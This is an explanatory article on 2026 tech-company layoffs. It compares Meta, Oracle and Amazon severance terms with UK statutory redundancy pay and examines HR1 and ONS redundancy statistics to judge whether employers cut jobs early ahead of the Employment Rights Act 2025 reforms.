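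Shares could have the opposite effect. Under the terms in Meta's US email, shares vested only until the last day of employment. A Washington employee whose job ended on 22 July would therefore miss a grant that vested in mid-August, while a London colleague on three months' notice might receive it, if her share plan allowed vesting during notice. The sum could be large, since Meta's median employee was paid a total of $388,200 in 2025, IBTimes UK reported.

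### Whether the comparison is fair

IBTimes UK's summary of its August article on the year's layoffs named the property website Zillow and the online marketplace Etsy, and invited readers to discover how UK redundancy payouts compare. Such a comparison can show how little British law guarantees a well-paid employee. To show that a company treats its British staff worse than its American staff, it would have to use the company's actual UK offer.

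Maximum payments can mislead in a similar way, because a typical employee receives less. In September, IBTimes UK put Salesforce's US maximum at 30 weeks' pay, between Oracle's 26 and Microsoft's 39. Thirty weeks' pay would be £51,923 for the 34-year-old. The British formula also stops at 30 weeks, but its limit on weekly pay caps the total at £22,530.

Comparing one company's offer with another's is fairer, and Meta's US staff still do better than at least some people in Britain. KPMG's March terms would give the 34-year-old £13,846 in redundancy pay, plus notice, while Meta's US formula leaves £32,885 after notice. KPMG is not a tech company, so this is weak evidence about British tech employers, but it shows that a UK package can be three times the statutory minimum and still much smaller than a large American one.

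A British employee may also give up more by signing, because with enough service she can bring an unfair dismissal claim. Most American employees have no general claim of that kind, although they can sue for discrimination and on some other grounds. The British employee therefore has a reason to ask for more than the US formula offers.

If Meta did use the formula in London, whether it included notice would matter more than the headline number of weeks. Suppose the 34-year-old had three months' contractual notice. If the 28 weeks included notice and statutory redundancy pay, she would get £48,462 in total, which is £21,456 more than her legal entitlement. If Meta paid notice on top, she would get £70,962. She would need to ask which calculation Meta was using before comparing her offer with a colleague's in California.

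## Oracle and Amazon: how far UK job losses can be counted

In Trading Platforms' June 2026 analysis, reported by HR Dive, the largest job cuts were at Oracle, the American database and cloud computing company, with 25,254 roles, and Amazon, with 16,600. Neither company appears to have published a UK figure. Official UK statistics leave out employers' names, so they do not show how many UK jobs either company cut.

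### Oracle

Oracle itself gave the firmest figure, saying in June that its workforce had shrunk by 21,000, or 13%, in the year to the end of May, according to The Irish Times' *Oracle to cut another 70 jobs in Ireland in AI cost-cutting push* (2026). Ingham's *Oracle sheds 21,000 jobs in a year as AI rewrites the payroll* (2026) reports that Oracle attributed the fall to its use of AI. The 21,000 is a net change, so it also reflects resignations and new hires. Trading Platforms' higher figure does not contradict Oracle's, because it counts only cuts made since January.

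In September, Oracle raised its estimate of the year's restructuring costs by $700 million to about $2.8 billion, mostly for severance. The increase was for "additional actions that we expect to take", as Stanciuc reported in *Oracle has set aside $700M more for job cuts* (2026). At the end of May, Oracle had about 49,000 employees in the US and 92,000 elsewhere. These figures don't show how many were in Britain.

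Like Meta's April memo, the filing could help a UK employee argue that consultation started too late, but only if Oracle's estimate already included a rough number of UK jobs.

Oracle did not disclose how many jobs it cut that month, and it kept hiring for AI and data centre roles, according to Hale (2026) in *Oracle lays off undisclosed number of employees in restructuring*. Information about the affected teams comes largely from staff. In *Oracle Cuts Jobs Across Engineering, Sales, Customer Success*, Millward (2026) reviewed dozens of LinkedIn posts by people who said they had just left. They had worked in engineering, customer success and other functions, on products including NetSuite, Cerner and Oracle's cloud infrastructure. These posts are reasonable evidence of which teams lost people, but they can't give a total because many people who lose their jobs never post about it.

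Better figures exist for Ireland and Romania. Oracle planned 70 more cuts in Ireland in October, after about 150 earlier in the year. In Romania, where it employs about 4,000 people, it cut around 500 jobs in June and roughly 400 in late 2025. Neither country is a good guide to Britain, where Oracle may have a different mix of teams.

The consequences of a procedural mistake also differ between the EU and Britain. According to Stanciuc, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in October 2025 that dismissals are invalid if the employer failed to notify the authorities of collective redundancies, and that the employer can't fix this afterwards. British courts do not have to follow EU rulings made since the end of 2020. An employer in London that forgets to send form HR1 risks a fine, but the dismissals still take effect.

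Oracle's UK redundancy terms do not appear to be public. In the US, it offered four weeks' pay plus an amount for length of service, up to 26 weeks in total, according to IBTimes UK. On those terms, the 34-year-old on £90,000 would get between £6,923 and £45,000. If each of her six years added one week's pay, she would get £17,308, almost four times her statutory redundancy pay of £4,506. At that rate, she would need 22 years' service to reach the maximum. She would also have to check whether the weeks include notice, as they did at Meta.

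### Amazon

Amazon has cut about 30,000 office jobs worldwide in two large rounds, and began cutting hundreds more in its stores and HR divisions shortly before Christmas 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Slashes More White-Collar Roles in Stores and HR Before Holidays* (2026). The 30,000 is so much higher than Trading Platforms' figure for this year because it includes the first round, which was in 2025.

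Another round, in October, did reach Britain. *Amazon to cut nearly 1,000 white-collar jobs across stores division* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that Amazon cut fewer than 1,000 white-collar jobs across the US, India and the UK, mainly in the division that runs its shopping website. That number is a press estimate. *Amazon job cuts hit hundreds as tech giant denies AI link* (Koopman, 2026) puts the worldwide total in the hundreds. The denial of a link to AI is Amazon's own position.

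The British share of the cuts could be a few people or several hundred. If fewer than 20 jobs were cut at each establishment, the cuts would not appear in the HR1 figures. If Amazon proposed 20 to 99 redundancies at one London office and began consulting on 8 October, nobody's job could end before 7 November.

The date matters more for the later round, if it includes UK jobs. If Amazon proposed 20 to 99 redundancies at one establishment and began consultation on 3 December, the first dismissal could not take effect until 2 January 2027, so the new unfair dismissal rules would apply to everyone in that group. No UK redundancy terms appear to be public for any of Amazon's rounds.

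Amazon also promised in October to create 30,000 entry-level jobs in the UK by 2030, with salaries starting at £31,000, according to Fortune's *Amazon cut 30,000 corporate jobs to focus on AI* (2026). The number matches Amazon's job cuts only by coincidence, since those cuts were worldwide and have already happened. The new jobs are also unlikely to help a redundant engineer. If Amazon offered one to the 34-year-old, she could refuse it with little risk to her redundancy pay, because a job at about a third of her salary would hardly count as a suitable alternative.

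### What the US and the UK publish

American employers send their mass-layoff notices to state authorities, and many states publish them with the employer's name, the site, the number of jobs and the date. Journalists could therefore report how many jobs Meta was cutting in Washington state and how many Salesforce was cutting at its headquarters. Trading Platforms drew on several of these state databases, which probably partly explains why its American total is so much higher than its totals for other countries. Britain's absence from its list doesn't mean that few British tech workers lost their jobs.

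British employers give their government similar details on form HR1. However, the Insolvency Service releases only monthly totals of forms, proposed redundancies and employers. These are on the government page *Publication of data on Advanced Notification of Redundancy Scheme* (2021), which was updated with figures for May 2026 on 3 June. The Office for National Statistics also publishes totals by region and industry, and its *Advanced notification of potential redundancies* gives weekly totals for Great Britain. Freedom of information requests have not added much detail. The Liquidation Centre, an insolvency business, used one to obtain figures for early 2026, but these were also totals.

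Employees at a company making large cuts can often find out more than the public. The employer must give staff representatives a copy of the HR1 form, so Oracle or Amazon employees can ask their representative how many redundancies the form lists for their office.

Company accounts are another source, but they are published months later. Large British companies have to state their average number of employees in the annual accounts they file at Companies House, and a private company generally has nine months from the end of its financial year to file them. If Oracle's main UK subsidiary has the same 31 May year end as its parent, its accounts for the year to May 2026 are due by the end of February 2027. They will show whether its workforce shrank, but won't separate redundancies from resignations. Amazon's office cuts could be hard to see in its accounts because its warehouse workforce is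 much larger.

### What the HR1 totals show

Employers proposed 56,396 redundancies in January and February 2026, 9% more than in the same months of 2025, according to Liquidation Centre figures reported in City AM's *Businesses brace for more layoffs as redundancy warnings climb to post-Pandemic high* (2026). The article puts the number of employers at 736, but some may be counted twice, because the official monthly figures count an employer once in each month it sends a form.

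The increase did not last. The table compares 2025 figures from the Insolvency Service's *Management information on Advanced Notification of Redundancy Scheme* (2025) with 2026 figures from *Redundancy*, a written answer business minister Blair McDougall gave to Parliament on 29 April.

| Month | Proposed redundancies, 2025 | Proposed redundancies, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 23,199 | 28,493 | +23% |
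| February | 28,706 | 27,903 | −3% |
| March | 31,825 | 27,153 | −15% |
| Total | 83,730 | 83,549 | −0.2% |

All of the rise came from January, and by the end of March the total was slightly below the previous year's. City AM's other headline figure, 315,605 proposed redundancies in 2025, was the highest since 2020 but only about 4% higher than in 2023. During the pandemic, 155,576 were proposed in June 2020 alone.

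Proposed redundancies were higher in October 2026 than in September 2026 or October 2025, according to Financial News' *Potential redundancies rise on month and year in October, ONS indicators show* (2026), but the article doesn't give the size of either increase. The Insolvency Service recorded about 25,500 proposed redundancies in October 2025.

None of these totals separates out tech. The ONS's industry breakdown combines information and communication with transportation and storage, so software firms share a category with hauliers and warehouses. The ONS also uses only the first industry code on each form. Amazon's office jobs might therefore count as retail, and KPMG's data staff would probably fall under banking and finance, which includes professional services.

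### Jobs notified and jobs lost

An employer's HR1 figure is usually higher than the number of people it dismisses. Suppose the company in the earlier example notifies the government of 120 redundancies in London. During consultation it finds other jobs for 25 people, and 10 more resign. It then dismisses 85, but the official total still includes all 120.

Some forms don't concern job losses, because employers must also send one if they plan to dismiss 20 or more people and rehire them on new terms. The ONS tries to remove these cases by deleting entries whose stated reason includes words such as "contractual", "transfer" or "move", but this could also remove real redundancies. For example, if a company wrote that it was cutting 50 London jobs because of a "transfer of work to Bucharest", the ONS would apparently leave them out.

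Across the economy, however, HR1 totals are lower than the number of people made redundant, because employers don't need to send a form for fewer than 20 redundancies at one establishment. The Labour Force Survey includes these smaller cuts because it asks households whether anyone has recently been made redundant. The survey estimate for the first quarter of 2026 was 126,000 redundancies, give or take 25,000 (ONS, 2026). Employers proposed 83,549 on HR1 forms in the same period. The two figures don't cover exactly the same people, since people leave weeks or months after their employer sends the form, and the survey also covers Northern Ireland.

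The ONS reported in February that the survey's redundancy rate was 4.9 per 1,000 employees in the last quarter of 2025. The rate fell to 4.2 in the first quarter of 2026. In May to July it was 3.9, or roughly 116,000 people, according to the ONS. That was slightly higher than a year earlier.

The ONS dataset RED02 divides the survey's redundancies by age, industry and region, so it is a source for a figure on information and communication. It suits the question better than the HR1 breakdown, but it needs caution because the margin of error is already about 20% for the whole country and will be much larger for one industry.

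### Whether employers cut jobs early to avoid the new law

In August, IBTimes UK's *Why Finance and Tech Employers Are Rushing to Cut Jobs* (2026) linked redundancy plans to the Employment Rights Act 2025, economic pressure and AI investment. The Act doubled the maximum protective award on 6 April 2026, and its unfair dismissal reforms start on 1 January 2027.

Much of the evidence for a rush is prediction. Lawyers told City AM in February that they expected a "clean up" before January. One of them, Stefan Martin of Hogan Lovells, thought employers would plan their cuts before the end of the year because of the unfair dismissal changes. Employment lawyers hear about such plans early, so their view deserves some weight, but they also earn money by advising on them.

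There is little sign that employers rushed to make redundancies before April to avoid the higher protective award. Those who did would have started consulting in the first quarter, when proposed redundancies were flat compared with the year before. The survey also shows little sign of a rush. In April, *Latest labour market estimates show slight fall in unemployment* (Heffernan, 2026) described a "low hire, low fire" labour market in which redundancies were falling.

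The effect of the January deadline is harder to assess. To dismiss people by 31 December, an employer had to start consulting by 16 November for 100 or more redundancies at one establishment, or by 1 December for 20 to 99, and earlier still for staff working long notice periods. A rush to beat the deadline should therefore show up in the October and November forms. The October increase is consistent with this, but it is weak evidence on its own because the totals vary a great deal. They doubled from 18,865 to 38,555 between September and November 2023, when no comparable reform was approaching.

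Employers have the most reason to hurry when dismissing people with between six months' and two years' service, who gain the right to claim unfair dismissal in January. They have less to gain by hurrying the dismissal of longer-serving employees, who can already claim. An employer that dismissed eight recent joiners in December would avoid unfair dismissal claims without having to send an HR1 form, so the notification figures could miss many of the early dismissals the lawyers predicted.

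British law is also a poor explanation for cuts that companies plan worldwide. Oracle also cut jobs in Romania and Ireland, where the Employment Rights Act does not apply. Microsoft made its voluntary departure offer in three other countries as well as the UK, though its UK volunteers will leave one day before the unfair dismissal reforms take effect. The Act may have influenced when some UK staff leave without causing the job cuts.

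Payroll tax is another common explanation, but it fits tech less well than other industries. In April 2025, employers' National Insurance rose from 13.8% of pay above £9,100 to 15% of pay above £5,000. This added £1,586 a year to the cost of employing the 34-year-old on £90,000, or 1.8% of her salary, and £794 for a moderator on £24,000, or 3.3%. The tax rise therefore gives employers more reason to cut low-paid jobs than engineering jobs.

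There is more evidence for weak demand. According to the ONS, the number of employees on UK payrolls fell by 101,000 in the year to July 2026, and vacancies in June to August were at their lowest since 2014, excluding the pandemic. In October, the ONS's *Labour market overview, UK* (2026) reported a further fall in vacancies, mainly at smaller firms, which said labour costs might be stopping them from recruiting. This evidence is more about hiring than dismissals, but when few other jobs are available, fewer people resign, so an employer that wants a smaller workforce has to make redundancies instead. KPMG gave this reason for its own cuts.

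*Labour Market Briefing* (Vigar, 2026) reports that the employment rate rose slightly to 75.4% in July to September, although vacancies were still falling.

AI spending probably explains layoffs at the largest tech companies better than any British tax or law does. Oracle was cutting some teams while recruiting for data centres. A researcher at Trading Platforms told HR Dive that most companies still lacked AI systems able to replace workers completely, and called the layoffs "pre-emptive cost cutting measures". Amazon's denial suggests that this doesn't explain every round of layoffs.

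The HR1 figures for December and January will be a better test of the claim about the new law. If many employers brought redundancies forward, proposed redundancies should fall sharply once it is too late to complete them before 1 January.
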